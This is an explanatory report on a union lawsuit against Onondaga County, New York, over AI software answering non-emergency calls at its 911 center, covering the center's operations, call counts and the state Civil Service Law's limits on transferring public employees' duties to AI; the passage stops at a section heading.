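# The lawsuit over AI answering non-emergency calls at Onondaga County's 911 center

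## The lawsuit and the 911 center

In October 2026 the Civil Service Employees Association (CSEA), a New York State public employees' union, sued Onondaga County over AI software at the county's 911 center. The software, here called the answering tool, holds spoken conversations with non-emergency callers. CSEA sued on behalf of the county's dispatchers, according to Police1's *N.Y. dispatcher union sues* (2026), and alleges that state law prohibits transferring government employees' work to AI software. It wants the court to stop the county from using the answering tool for certain non-emergency calls, Jon Moss reported in *Dispatchers Union Sues Over AI Handling Some Calls* (2026), a story for the local news site syracuse.com that the trade magazine Officer reprinted on October 13.

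Much else about the case is unknown, including which court has it, when CSEA filed it, and whether the union asks for anything beyond an end to the automated answering, such as a declaration that the county broke the law. The union had probably filed by October 8, because the photograph that ran with the story on Police1, a news site for police officers, has that date in its file name. The allegation, as Police1 summarizes it, closely matches section 80(10) of New York's Civil Service Law, a recent provision that limits what public employers may do to employees and their duties by using AI.

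### How a 911 center works

A 911 center answers calls to 911, the emergency number in the United States, and sends police, fire or ambulance crews. A call-taker finds out from the caller what is wrong and where, and types this into a computer. A dispatcher reads the entry, sends a crew and tracks the crew until it finishes. In many centers the same people do both jobs, sometimes on the same shift.

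According to the Onondaga County Department of Emergency Communications, which runs the county's 911 center, a telephone company's system passes each incoming call to an available call-taker, whatever number the caller dialed. For a 911 call from a landline, the call-taker's screen shows a name, a number and an address. For a mobile phone, it shows at best a position accurate to about 100 meters, so the call-taker has to ask where the caller is.

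If the caller needs a crew, the call-taker opens an incident in the computer-aided dispatch system with a verified location and one of 178 incident types. These range from parking complaints and loud music to cardiac emergencies, gunfire and burning buildings. The system uses the type to route the incident to the right police, fire or ambulance dispatcher, and it recommends units based on which are free and where they are posted. When a crime is in progress or has just happened, the dispatcher sends the nearest police car from any agency. Less urgent police investigations wait for the caller's preferred agency. The crew reads the details on a computer in its vehicle.

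The phone book lists ten-digit "non-emergency" numbers for the county's police, fire and ambulance agencies, and all of them ring at the 911 center. The same call-takers who answer 911 answer these calls, according to the Onondaga County Department of Emergency Communications' *Frequently Asked Questions*. A person who only wants to know whether someone is in jail, or how to reach the dog warden, therefore speaks first to an emergency call-taker, who transfers the call to an information call-taker. The caller may then wait on hold. The department asks callers on hold not to hang up and redial, because they would lose their place and tie up an emergency call-taker again.

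Non-emergency calls involve different kinds of work. An information call-taker can answer a request for a phone number without involving a dispatcher. A complaint about a blocked driveway may eventually require an officer, so a call-taker has to create an incident and a dispatcher has to assign it. County officials have mentioned both kinds of call when describing the answering tool's purpose.

The center also diverted calls from its emergency staff before it used software to do so. The Onondaga County Legislature's *Public Safety Committee Minutes* (2025) for October 21 describe Nurse Navigation, which diverts low-urgency medical calls, and another program that diverts low-risk mental health calls. Under the second program, crisis counselors from 988, the national mental health line, were due to work on the center's operations floor around the clock. Both programs transfer callers from the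 911 call-taker to another person.

### The Onondaga center and its staff

Onondaga County lies in central New York and includes the city of Syracuse. Its 911 center serves nearly half a million people, and the Onondaga County Department of Emergency Communications calls it one of the largest accredited 911 centers in the state. The department's *2024 Annual Report* (2025) records 94 police, fire and ambulance agencies that the center dispatched that year. Many of them are small, as the county has 55 volunteer fire and rescue agencies. Staff answered 91% of emergency calls within ten seconds, which the department says met state law and professional standards.

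The same report gives a staffing total of 145, with 125 full-time posts and 20 part-time staff. It also lists 15 vacancies, but it is unclear whether the 125 includes them. The largest group is the 73 full-time public safety dispatchers. There are 25 supervisors of dispatch operations and only 11 full-time public safety telecommunicators, the position from which dispatchers are promoted.

These titles do not separate people who talk to callers from people who send crews. The center gives a "stork pin" to call-takers who guide a caller through a birth before an ambulance arrives, and two of the 2024 recipients had the title of dispatcher. So a lawsuit on behalf of "dispatchers" can be about answering the phone.

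The department has struggled to keep its posts full. In 2024 it hired a record 26 people but lost 27. By October 2025 staffing was almost back to the funded level, but Julie Corn, the department's commissioner, told county legislators that this level was too low. A staffing analysis had found that the center needed 17 more people, according to the Onondaga County Legislature minutes. Corn did not specify how many of the 17 would be call-takers.

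### The union

CSEA represents government workers in many occupations, including emergency dispatch. Newsday reports that it represents about 4,200 county employees in Nassau County, on Long Island, among them some 200 support staff at the district attorney's office. The union's connection with Onondaga's 911 center predates the AI software. In an earlier case, a *Memorandum-Decision and Order* by federal judge David Hurd used "CSEA" as the abbreviation for the union's Onondaga Local 834 and "E-911" for the county's emergency communications department. It is unknown whether Local 834 is a party to the 2026 suit.

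The union had already challenged an employer's use of AI a year earlier. On September 26, 2025, it filed a claim accusing the Nassau district attorney's office of using AI to undercut members' overtime pay in breach of their labor contract, according to PoliticsNY's *Union says DA office used AI to undercut overtime* (2025). That claim went to the Public Employment Relations Board (PERB), the state agency that decides disputes under New York's law on collective bargaining by public employees. In Onondaga the union has gone to court, and its allegation, as far as the published summaries show, concerns a statutory ban on moving work to software.

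### From the choice of vendor to the lawsuit

On June 17, 2025, the county legislature's Public Safety Committee heard that the 911 center had chosen Prepared, a New York City company that makes AI products for such centers. The Onondaga County Legislature's *Public Safety Committee Minutes* (2025) list three products. The first transcribes, translates and summarizes calls for the call-taker. The second checks during a call whether the call-taker has asked the questions the center considers important. The third, which officials call "non-emergency triage", would answer calls that staff were then transferring to a colleague on the information line. Grants covered about $90,000 of the cost in 2025, and officials expected to spend $250,000 to $300,000 the next year. The lawsuit reportedly concerns only the answering tool.

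By the time Corn returned to the committee on October 21, 2025, Axon, which sells technology to police forces and the military, had acquired Prepared. All the products were in testing, and the answering tool would take several more months to build. Corn now gave barking dogs and parking complaints as examples of calls it would handle, a wider range than the information line she had described in June. The Onondaga County Legislature minutes describe the tool as the point where "a body is saved", which presumably means a staff member freed for other calls. They also record an assurance that the AI products would not replace human beings. The county planned a publicity campaign to tell residents about the changes.

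The answering tool was still a plan on April 21, 2026, when Corn told the legislature's Public Safety Committee that non-emergency calls made up about a third of the center's daily total and that moving them to "an AI bot" would let employees concentrate on emergencies, according to the Onondaga County Legislature's *Public Safety Committee Minutes* (2026). She said a policy committee that includes the county's public safety agencies had reviewed the AI system. Charles Garland, who chairs the Public Safety Committee, asked whether a planned expansion of the building would also mean hiring. Corn would not discuss hiring, but she said that the person currently dedicated to answering non-emergency calls "will be freed up". Her remark is relevant to the suit because it shows that an employee was doing the work the county planned to give to software. At the same meeting, the committee approved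 $4 million in borrowing for a new telephone system, which officials said would integrate well with the AI products.

The rollout began with transcription. By May 15, dispatchers could read a live transcript of a call, and the system was producing summaries, NCC News (2026) reported. Central Current's *Onondaga County begins using AI to translate, transcribe and summarize 911 calls*, a local news report online by early June, put the year's spending at $350,000. Justin Sayles, a spokesman for the county executive, told the outlet that in the future, calls to the ten-digit numbers would go directly to the bot.

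County leaders announced AI tools for the 911 center on July 8, according to CNY Signal's *Onondaga County to Enhance 911 Services with AI Tools* (2026). Advance Local's *Onondaga County launches AI tool to help 911 center dispatchers handle calls* adds that callers would soon be able to share live video of a scene. The announced tools seem to have been meant to help staff, and neither outlet mentions software that answers callers by itself.

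The exact date the answering tool took its first real call is unknown. It was probably between early June, when the county still described the tool as upcoming, and October, when Police1 described it as answering some calls. The date could matter if the court has to decide which duties employees were performing when the software arrived.

Officer reprinted Moss's story on October 13, and Police1 published its version on October 14. These are the latest known reports on the case. It is unknown whether the county has answered the complaint, and no hearing, ruling or settlement had come to light by early December 2026.

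## How the answering tool works and how many calls it takes

The answering tool speaks with non-emergency callers in place of a call-taker. Most of what is known about how it works comes from county officials who spoke before it took its first real call, so some details may have changed.

### The path of a call

Callers can reach the tool by dialing one of the center's ten-digit numbers or by being transferred from 911. County spokesman Justin Sayles told Central Current that call-takers would still answer 911 calls, identify the non-emergencies as they do now, and transfer those callers to the software.

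Under the county's first plan, a call-taker would have spoken to each caller before the software did, according to the Onondaga County Legislature's June 2025 minutes. Under the later plan, someone who dials the Syracuse police department's ten-digit number about a badly parked car speaks to the software first. The county may not have connected every ten-digit line, since Police1 describes the tool as answering "some" non-emergency calls.

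Officials told the legislature's Public Safety Committee in June 2025 that the tool "sounds like a real person and responds like a real person". Such software usually turns the caller's speech into text, uses a language model to write a reply, and reads the reply aloud in a synthetic voice. It is unknown which model Prepared uses, what questions the tool asks, or whether it tells callers that they are talking to software.

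If the caller only wants information, the tool can handle the call by itself, giving the answer aloud and following up with a text message. Julie Corn, who runs the 911 center, told the committee in October 2025 that the text would contain "the right information and place to go", according to the Onondaga County Legislature's minutes.

If a complaint about a barking dog or a parked car requires an officer, someone must create an incident for a dispatcher to assign. It is unknown whether the answering tool creates the incident, passes its notes to a call-taker who does, or refers the caller to another office. If a call-taker still has to read the notes and enter the incident, the software has taken over only the conversation.

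County officials have mentioned two reasons for the tool to transfer a caller to a person. Sayles said that it would do so if the caller mentioned "key emergency words or scenarios". Officials also said in June 2025 that it could transfer an irate caller back to a human "if needed". It is unknown whether a calm caller can reach a person by asking for one.

The first kind of handover matters because people sometimes report emergencies on the ten-digit lines. According to the Onondaga County Department of Emergency Communications, these calls take longer to process because they arrive without the automatic number and location information that comes with a 911 call. In 2024 the center received 7,069 calls on the lines of the county's fire service and the Syracuse Fire Department, but it does not record how many were about fires. Before the county introduced the tool, call-takers gave calls on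 the ten-digit lines the same priority as 911 calls. Now a caller who reports a fire on a line connected to the tool has to go through the tool before a call-taker can act. The call-taker may then have to ask for the address again, unless the tool passes it on.

In April 2026, Charles Garland, who chairs the committee, asked whether the center had checks to keep emergency calls from going to an automated system by mistake. Corn said it did, and that the center's own policies governed everything it did with AI. The Onondaga County Legislature's minutes do not record her describing a particular safeguard.

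The emergency words that Sayles mentioned are one such safeguard. A list of words is simple for a 911 center to check and change. It may send some callers to a call-taker unnecessarily, such as someone asking when the fire department holds its open house, but this does little damage. Missing an emergency is more serious. A caller might report a smell of gas, or a neighbor who has not answered the door for three days, without using any word on the list. Sayles's reference to "scenarios" suggests that the tool also responds to the situation a caller describes. It is unknown which words and scenarios the county chose, or how it tested them.

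Oneida County, also in central New York, began using a Prepared system for non-emergency calls several months before Onondaga did. That system and a second Prepared product went live on March 10, 2026 (Oneida County, 2026). The non-emergency system is meant for routine inquiries, often from residents who have called a local police or fire department, according to WRVO's *Oneida County uses AI to enhance 911 operations* (2026).

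#### Records of the conversation

The Onondaga County Department of Emergency Communications records every phone call it receives and keeps the recordings for one year, or longer if someone asks it to hold a particular one. It keeps entries in the dispatch system for three years. These rules predate the answering tool but presumably apply to its calls as well.

People still answer emergency calls. For those calls, Sayles told Central Current, the center saves the recording, the call-taker's notes and the AI transcript separately so that staff can compare them, and only the notes can be edited. It is unknown whether the center keeps similar records when the tool answers. Such records could be useful in the lawsuit because they would show what kinds of calls the software handles and how often it cannot complete a call and transfers the caller.

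### The county's other AI products

Prepared's two other products work while a call-taker is on the line. Corn said in October 2025 that the transcription product could translate more than 20 languages, although Central Current later reported that live translation was still to come. The transcription product also helps find the caller's location and brings up earlier incidents. The call-taker still takes notes, and a person writes the messages sent to crews.

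The quality-checking product reminds call-takers to ask important questions they have forgotten, and it can flag calls that should go to a nurse or a mental health counselor. Staff already reviewed calls for quality, but officials said the results could take weeks or months, too late to change how a call turned out.

The county's descriptions do not always clearly separate the products. For instance, the June 2025 minutes list supervisor alerts under the answering tool. The software would alert a supervisor to a call about infant CPR or multiple gunshots, or when the voice of a caller or call-taker became tense. These alerts make sense only for calls that staff are handling, so they probably belong to the quality-checking product. In October 2025, Corn also told legislators about a "dashboard", which does not talk to callers either but would let staff ask questions of the center's data, such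 as how many shootings the county had that week.

When Corn said in April 2026 that AI would "in no way" replace the call-taker, she was describing the transcription product, not software that answers the phone. Shinjeng Lin, an AI expert, told NCC News that May that AI's role was not to take call-takers' jobs, but that report was also about transcription and summaries rather than answering calls.

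### Purchase and cost

In June 2025 officials described Prepared to the committee as a small company with customers in 49 states and a staff growing to about 100. They said its technology was remarkable compared with Amazon's and other transcription services, and that it acted on customers' suggestions. It is unknown which other companies the county considered for the answering tool, or whether it invited bids.

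Axon now owns Prepared, and by April 2026 Corn was calling the product "Prepared by Axon" or "Axon 911". In a press release after the purchase, Axon described Prepared as a way of "owning the first 120 seconds" of an emergency call, Central Current reported.

The tool in the lawsuit is almost certainly Prepared's. It is the only product for answering non-emergency calls that county officials are known to have discussed, and they still described it as Prepared's in April 2026, about six months before news of the suit.

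The 2026 price of $350,000 is $50,000 to $100,000 more than officials had expected in June 2025. The money came from the department's 2026 budget, and the county will consider each year whether to renew. The price appears to cover all of Prepared's products. Nobody has published a separate price for the answering tool, so its cost per call is unknown.

Officials had told the committee that Prepared's translation would let the county stop paying for interpreters, whom the center used on 1,682 calls in 2024. The county had not made that saving by the time of Central Current's report, and Sayles said it would keep its contract with Voiance, which provides live interpreters by phone. He expected software to translate live calls in the future.

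### How many calls

There is no known count of the calls the tool has answered. Officials have only estimated how many non-emergency calls the center receives, and their estimates differ.

In June 2025 officials said the center took almost 200,000 non-emergency calls a year, or about 550 a day. In October Corn spoke of "hundreds of thousands". When a committee member asked, she said publicity for the tool would not lead more people to call. In April 2026 she said non-emergency calls were "about a third of what we get a day" and gave a figure of 1,000 to 1,200 a day.

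Her wording makes clear that the "third" is the share of all calls that are non-emergency, not the share of non-emergency calls that the software answers. The center received 523,660 calls in 2024, and a third of that is about 175,000 a year, or 477 a day. A third of the 200,000 non-emergency calls would be only about 67,000 a year, or 183 a day.

It is less clear which calls Corn meant by "1,000 to 1,200 a day". If she meant non-emergency calls, there would be 365,000 to 438,000 a year. That is at least 70% of all the calls the center received in 2024, which contradicts the "third" she gave. If she meant all calls, a third would be 333 to 400 a day, or at most 146,000 a year, well below the 200,000 that officials had given ten months earlier. Her range would also be too low, because the center averaged 1,431 calls a day in 2024.

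The Onondaga County Department of Emergency Communications' annual report offers a possible explanation. In a passage about complaints, it lists 391,345 "operational non-emergency calls received/made" in 2024, or 1,069 a day, which is within Corn's range. But that number is exactly the sum of the landline, mobile and internet-phone calls to 911 in a table elsewhere in the report, so the label is probably a mistake. If Corn's figure came from this passage, it probably also counts calls to 911 rather than non-emergency calls.

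The department's counts by type of line are a better guide. They cover the three years before the county began using Prepared's software.

| Calls received | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Calls to 911 that staff answered | 349,554 | 389,532 | 391,345 |
| Ten-digit lines | 90,349 | 91,306 | 86,697 |
| Information line | 16,806 | 13,870 | 11,311 |
| Callers who hung up before an answer | 23,134 | 27,734 | 34,307 |
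| Total | 479,843 | 522,442 | 523,660 |
| Ten-digit and information lines as a share of the total | 22.3% | 20.1% | 18.7% |

The total for 2023 is the sum of the rows. The department's printed total of 555,442 is 33,000 too high, which looks like a typing error.

By this measure, non-emergency calls make up about a fifth of the total, and both their number and their share fell from 2022 to 2024. The ten-digit and information lines together received 98,008 calls in 2024, about half of the officials' figure of 200,000. This may slightly overstate the number of non-emergencies, because some callers on the ten-digit lines had emergencies and the information line's figure may include transferred callers whom the center had already counted.

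But the lines do not capture every non-emergency, because people also dial 911 about problems such as barking dogs. For the officials' estimate to be right, about 102,000 of the calls to 911 in 2024, or roughly one in four, must have been non-emergencies. That is plausible, but the department does not publish a count. Officials may instead have included some of the 120,957 calls that the center's administrative staff received that year, which are not in the table. The two figures, a third of all calls and almost 200,000 a year, are close to each other, since 200,000 would be 38% of the 2024 total.

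How many of these calls reach the software depends on which lines the county has connected:

- If the tool has taken over only the information line, as the county first planned, it would get about 31 calls a day at the 2024 rate.
- If it also answers all the ten-digit lines, it would get about 268 a day. More than half of the calls on the ten-digit lines in 2024 came through the Syracuse police department's number, so that one connection would make a large difference.
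- If call-takers also transfer every non-emergency call that comes in on 911, the number could approach the officials' 550 a day.

The highest figure is probably too high, because the tool reportedly answers only some non-emergency calls and hands some callers back to a person.

These differences change how much work is at stake. Only eight staff members answered more than 10,000 calls each in 2024. At 10,000 calls a person per year, the information line would need about one person, the ten-digit and information lines together about ten, and 200,000 calls would need 20. These estimates are rough, because a request for a phone number may take less time than a report of a crash. The one employee Corn expected the tool to free could have handled the information line's 31 calls a day. The officials' figure of 550 calls a day would mean 23 an hour, day and night, so most of those calls must have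 gone to the call-takers who also answer 911.

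## What New York law says about AI and public employees' duties

Section 80(10) of New York's Civil Service Law bars public employers, including counties, from moving duties that their employees currently perform to an AI system. It comes from the Legislative Oversight of Automated Decision-making in Government Act, or LOADinG Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2024. The legislature has revised the act three times since then, and section 80(10) did not name county employees until the latest revision.

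CSEA's complaint almost certainly relies on section 80(10) of the Civil Service Law, although the published summaries give no section number. Police1's description of the union's claim matches that section's ban on transferring duties, and the automatic keywords on Officer's reprint of *Dispatchers Union Sues Over AI Handling Some Calls* include "Civil Service Law". The LOADinG Act also added similar bans to the Education Law, but those protect the staff of schools and public universities, not county 911 employees.

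### The protections in section 80(10)

Most of section 80 concerns layoffs. The codified text, the New York State Senate's *Suspension or demotion upon the abolition or reduction of positions* (2025), generally requires a public employer that abolishes positions to lay off the most recently appointed employees first. The AI provisions are at the end, in subdivision 10. The New York State Senate's text of chapter 86 of 2026, the latest revision, contains their current wording.

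Subdivision 10 first provides that an employer's use of AI may not affect employees' rights under an existing union contract. It also may not change which union represents them or disturb the union's bargaining relationship with the employer under the Taylor Law, New York's law on collective bargaining by public employees. For example, if a contract lets senior staff choose their shifts first, the employer must still let them do so after it installs the software.

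The displacement clause bars any use of AI that results in "discharge, displacement or loss of position". It also covers "partial displacement", which includes cutting employees' "non-overtime" hours, their pay or their benefits. The county would break the law if it cut a call-taker's regular week from 40 hours to 30 because software had taken some of the calls. The word "non-overtime" suggests that an employee who loses only overtime hours has no claim, although a union could argue that overtime pay is part of wages. The clause also forbids using AI in a way that impairs an existing union contract.

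The transfer clause matters most to the lawsuit. Under it, the use of AI may not result in the "transfer of existing duties and functions currently performed by employees" of a county, or of another listed employer, to an AI system. The legislature joined the displacement clause and the transfer clause with "or", so an employer has to avoid both results. A county that keeps every employee at full pay could still break the law by giving software part of their work. *New York's LOADinG Act*, a Manhattan Institute policy brief that criticizes the law, interprets the transfer clause the same way.

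Several features of the transfer clause affect how much it covers:

- It applies to what the use of AI results in, so an employer's good intentions do not seem to be a defense.
- It protects "duties and functions", which are smaller units than jobs. The legislature set no minimum amount of work that has to move before the ban applies.
- It covers only work that employees already do, since the duties have to be both "existing" and "currently performed".
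- It applies only when the work goes to an AI system. When the Onondaga center sends callers to a nurse or a crisis counselor, the work goes to other people, and the transfer clause has no bearing on it.

Subdivision 10 ends by providing that the use of AI may not alter existing employees' rights, benefits and privileges, including their terms of employment, civil service status and membership in a bargaining unit, the group of jobs for which a union negotiates. Civil service status includes whether an employee has a permanent appointment or is still on probation. The statute's sentence is ungrammatical, because it begins by forbidding employers to alter these things and ends by requiring that they "shall be preserved and protected". In some of the parallel provisions for schools, the legislature split the same words into two sentences that make sense. The error probably doesn't change the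 law's effect, since both halves protect the same things.

Section 80 has another subdivision numbered 10, which is not specific to AI. It keeps the section from overriding any union contract that gives employees greater rights. A union that had negotiated a stricter limit on AI than the statute's could therefore still enforce its contract.

The legislature did not define "transfer", "displacement" or "duties and functions". It made no exception for short-staffed employers, for software that improves a service, or for work that employees would be glad to lose. Section 80(10) sets no penalty and names no agency to enforce it. The Manhattan Institute searched court decisions, PERB decisions and public administrative records and found no formal dispute under the statute, but cautioned that complaints to PERB often do not become public for a year or more. The court in the Onondaga case may therefore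 have no earlier ruling on the transfer clause to follow.

### What counts as an AI system

Section 80(10) takes its definition of an "artificial intelligence system" from section 103-e of the State Technology Law. That section mainly requires a state office to keep a public inventory of the AI systems that state agencies use, and counties do not have to report to it. But section 80(10) uses only the definition, which is not limited to systems that belong to the state.

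The definition in the New York State Senate's *Artificial intelligence (AI) inventory* has two main requirements. The system must make "predictions, recommendations, or decisions" that influence a real or virtual environment, in pursuit of objectives that people have set. Its use must also be able to affect the public in a way the section describes. The definition lists some of the technologies it covers, including machine learning, generative AI and large language models, the kind of software behind modern chatbots.

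It also excluded basic calculations, basic automation and "pre-recorded rule-based conditional logic response systems with predefined triggers", such as a phone menu where the caller presses 2 to hear a recording of the jail's visiting hours. The exclusion does not cover software that composes its own answers with a language model. A county could apparently move its whole information line to a recorded menu without breaking the transfer clause, even though the same employees would lose the same calls as they would to AI.

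Some products combine a language model with fixed rules. A program might use the model to talk with callers but follow a fixed rule when a caller says "fire". Such a program probably still counts as an AI system, because the definition includes systems that use a large language model and does not require them to use only that.

The remaining requirement is that the system, when used, may "directly impact the public". A system does this if its use would control, materially affect or "meaningfully influence" the outcome of activities that bear on the public's safety, welfare or rights. Most of the legislature's examples are decisions about individuals, in fields such as policing, housing, hiring, health care and government benefits, but the list also includes "the functioning of emergency services or critical infrastructure", which makes software at a 911 center an obvious candidate. The county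 has some room to argue that answering routine calls doesn't qualify, because a request for the dog warden's number has much less to do with public safety than a report of a fire.

The word "may" probably makes the requirement easier to meet, because CSEA would only have to show that using a system could change the outcome of a call, not that it had already done so in a particular case.

Software that helps an employee is harder to classify. The Manhattan Institute, a think tank, gives the example of an AI program that drafts documents for a government worker who remains responsible for the final version. Read narrowly, the definition excludes this program because it makes no decisions. But the program may be covered if a letter it drafts meaningfully influences whether someone receives a benefit. The institute expects cautious agencies to treat most such programs as covered, because a wrong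 guess could bring a union complaint.

### Four laws in fourteen months

The LOADinG Act did not begin as a labor law. Senator Kristen Gonzalez and Assemblyman Steve Otis introduced it in June 2023 to regulate how state agencies use software to make decisions, and for a year the bill contained nothing about employment. Gonzalez added the labor protections in an amendment on June 3, 2024, three days before both houses passed the bill, according to the Manhattan Institute. Hochul signed it on December 21 as chapter 674 of 2024. (New York gives each new law a chapter number for the year.)

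Legislators then changed the act repeatedly. The following table compares the four versions.

| | Chapter 674 (December 2024) | Chapter 96 (February 2025) | Chapter 711 (December 2025) | Chapter 86 (February 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employers under the labor protections | State agencies | State agencies | Adds school districts and public universities | Adds counties, cities, towns and villages |
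| Software under the labor protections | Automated decision-making systems | AI systems | AI systems and automated decision-making tools | AI systems |
| Ban on transferring existing duties | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ban on transferring future duties | Yes | Repealed | No | No |
| Impact assessments | State agencies | Repealed | All government agencies | Repealed |
| Human review | State agencies | Repealed | All government agencies | Repealed |

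#### The original act

Chapter 674 restricted state agencies' use of automated systems for public assistance benefits and for anything else with a material effect on people's rights, safety or welfare. An agency could use such a system only under "meaningful human review". The reviewer had to understand the system's risks, be trained in its use, and have the authority to change its decisions. The act also required agencies to assess a system's likely effects before using it.

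The original act's labor protections went further than today's by barring the transfer of "future duties and functions ordinarily performed by employees" as well as existing duties. If a state agency had opened a new telephone helpline, for instance, it could not have given the calls to software, even though no employee had ever answered them. The Manhattan Institute found no obvious precedent for such a rule in American public-sector labor law.

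#### The first revision

The ban on transferring future duties lasted about two months and never took effect. In February 2025 Hochul signed chapter 96, a "chapter amendment". Such a law revises one the governor has just signed, usually on terms the governor and legislative leaders settled privately beforehand. The New York State Assembly's text of chapter 96 shows the deleted passages in brackets, including the ban and the human-review requirement. In a memorandum, Gonzalez called some provisions of the 2024 act unnecessarily burdensome, but because the negotiations were private, it is unclear who wanted the ban removed.

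The deletion may help employers in later disputes. The legislature drafted a ban on giving software new work of the kind employees already do, then removed it but kept the ban on transferring existing duties. An employer can therefore argue that the transfer clause does not protect work that first arises after it adopts the software.

Chapter 96 moved the surviving labor protections into the Civil Service Law as section 80(10), effective July 1, 2025. The Manhattan Institute says the core protections passed into the new section almost word for word. That is true of the bans themselves, but the legislature narrowed the range of software they cover. The 2024 act covered "automated decision-making systems", including systems that applied predefined rules. Chapter 96 replaced these with "artificial intelligence systems" and adopted the definition that excludes rule-based software.

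#### The expansion and the second revision

The legislature tried again in June 2025, when it passed the bill that became chapter 711. That bill, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the state technology law* (2025), restored impact assessments and a form of human review, and extended both to every government agency in the state, including counties. An agency would have had to test an automated tool for accuracy, bias, security weaknesses and risks to public health or safety. It would have had to send the assessment to the governor and legislative leaders at least 30 days before using the tool, publish it on the agency's website, and repeat the assessment at least every two years. If an assessment found biased results, the agency would have had to stop using the tool.

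These requirements were to take effect one year after the bill became law. They never did, because Hochul signed another chapter amendment, chapter 86, in February 2026. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the state technology law* (2026) shows that the amendment's opening sections repealed the whole article on assessments and human review. They also repealed a planned second inventory of state software and a rule that agencies report their existing automated tools to the legislature.

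The repeal limits what the public can learn about Onondaga County's software. An impact assessment would probably have covered matters that remain unknown, such as how the county tested the answering tool's emergency words. Under the current act, a county only has to list the software it uses for employment decisions, such as hiring and discipline, and only "to the extent feasible". It does not have to list software that answers the public's calls.

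Chapter 86 removed the rules on assessments but widened the labor protections. It extended the transfer clause and the protection of employment terms to employees of counties, cities, towns, villages and several kinds of district. It also removed automated decision-making tools, which chapter 711 had added, from section 80(10), so the section again covers only AI systems.

Unions supported expanding the labor protections. CSEA backed the 2025 bill, according to its legislative summary, *This Year in Albany 2025* (2025). The Professional Staff Congress, which represents staff at the City University of New York, reported that it had worked with the state teachers' union and lawmakers on the wording of the amendments. The protections affect many workers. Outside New York City, local governments and school districts employed about 452,000 people full time in 2022, more than 60% of them in school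 districts, according to the Manhattan Institute.

### When counties came under the law, and when it expires

CSEA's flyer *Protecting Local Government Employees from Artificial Intelligence* gives December 19, 2025 as the date the protections for county employees took effect, and July 1, 2025 as the date for state employees. The December date at first seems too early, because Hochul did not sign the amendment that names county employees until February 2026.

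Under the last section of chapter 86, the amendment to section 80(10) takes effect on the same date as the December law it amends, according to the New York State Senate's text. That law took effect as soon as Hochul signed it, except for requirements delayed by a year. The February amendment is therefore retroactive by about two months, and CSEA's date is correct.

Other documents can give a different impression. The codified copy of section 80 that the New York State Senate published in September 2025 still has the wording of chapter 96, and its transfer clause protects only employees of the state, its agencies and its public authorities. Chapter 711 kept that phrase in December and repeated it in the new provisions for school districts, whose employees do not work for the state. This looks like a copying mistake, and chapter 86 corrected it by substituting "school district". CSEA's page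 for union members, *Protecting Workers from Artificial Intelligence*, leaves counties out of its list of covered employers, but the flyer and the statute both include them.

County employees may have had some protection even earlier. Unlike the transfer clause, the displacement clause has never listed the employers it covers, and the layoff rules in the rest of section 80 apply to local governments as well as the state. A union could therefore have argued in the summer of 2025 that the law already barred counties from laying people off because of AI. However, the Manhattan Institute, discussing CSEA's September 2025 claim against the Nassau district attorney's office, treats counties as outside the law at that time.

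Whether the transfer clause began covering county employees in December 2025 or February 2026 probably makes no difference for the answering tool, which was apparently not yet taking calls in early June 2026. Onondaga chose its vendor in June 2025, before the clause applied to counties, but the legislature made no exception for software that an employer had already selected or bought.

Section 80(10) expires on July 1, 2028. Chapter 96 set that date, and the two later laws did not change it. Chapter 711 had no expiry date of its own when Hochul signed it, but chapter 86 gave it the same one. The State Technology Law's definition of an AI system has no expiry date, and neither does the other subdivision 10, which protects stronger union contracts.

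Unless the legislature extends section 80(10), the ban on transferring duties will expire less than 21 months after the first reports of CSEA's suit. The section contains no rule for cases still in court when it expires, or for court orders already made under it. If the Onondaga case is slow, or if the losing side appeals, the expiry date could limit how long a union victory would keep the county from using the answering tool.

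## The union's case

CSEA argues that Onondaga County broke state law by giving union members' work to AI software. The published summaries contain no further reasons, but the union could find considerable support in the statute and in county officials' own remarks about the tool.

### The argument in the lawsuit

CSEA has to show that employees were handling non-emergency calls when the county introduced the software. County officials have largely confirmed this, describing in Onondaga County Legislature minutes how staff passed these calls to a colleague on the information line. The county's main reason for buying the tool, to relieve staff of routine calls, also helps CSEA because it implies that staff were handling them.

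The union can also argue that the county gave the software the work of sorting calls as well as answering questions. Sorting is arguably a separate duty, and a more skilled one. When a person answered every ten-digit line, that person decided whether the caller had an emergency. If a line now goes straight to the tool, the software sorts those calls first. The argument is weaker for 911 calls, because a call-taker still decides whether to transfer them to the tool.

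It is unknown which of the center's employees answered the information line. CSEA sued on behalf of dispatchers, but the center also employs telecommunicators, supervisors and administrative staff, and it is unclear whether CSEA represents them all. This may not matter much to whether the county broke the law, since the transfer clause protects duties performed by county employees, whatever their title or union.

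A union has practical reasons to want a law that protects duties as well as jobs. An employer with as much turnover as the Onondaga center can shrink its staff without dismissing anyone, by leaving posts empty when people resign. The union would then struggle to prove that software had eliminated any particular employee's job. The transfer clause lets it object as soon as the software starts taking calls. There is no sign that Onondaga County plans to shrink its staff this way, and its officials say the center is short of staff.

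The union's claim does not depend on anyone losing a job, so the county's assurance that its AI products would not replace human beings does not address it.

CSEA also does not have to show that the tool makes mistakes. It can therefore avoid a technical dispute in which the county and its vendor would hold most of the evidence, such as call recordings and counts of how often the tool transfers a caller to a person.

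### Overtime, judgment and trust

Dispatchers may also object to the tool because it could reduce their overtime. At a center with vacancies, the remaining staff often cover unfilled shifts for extra pay, and they could lose some of it if the software lets the center run a shift with fewer people. The displacement clause probably does not protect overtime, so the transfer clause would be a better basis for a complaint. It is unknown whether the tool has reduced overtime in Onondaga, and CSEA is not known to have raised the issue there.

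Dispatchers could also argue that software will miss emergencies a trained person would recognize, or that callers will not trust it. The complaint may include these objections, but neither CSEA nor the Onondaga dispatchers are known to have raised them publicly. It is unknown whether the county negotiated with the union before it introduced the tool.

DC 37, another public employees' union in the state, represents New York City workers and has set out its general view of AI in *Making AI Work for Labor* (Rodriguez, 2026), an article on its website. The union objects when AI threatens to replace union jobs or "severely impact workers' job duties". The article's first example of work that employers hand to AI is answering calls. Brittany Stinson, deputy director of the union's political action and legislation department, says in the article that AI can support employees but that employers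 also use it to save money by displacing them. She wants unions to help decide how employers introduce it.

DC 37's position is milder than the transfer clause, which applies even when the effect on an employee's duties is slight.

### CSEA's campaign for the law

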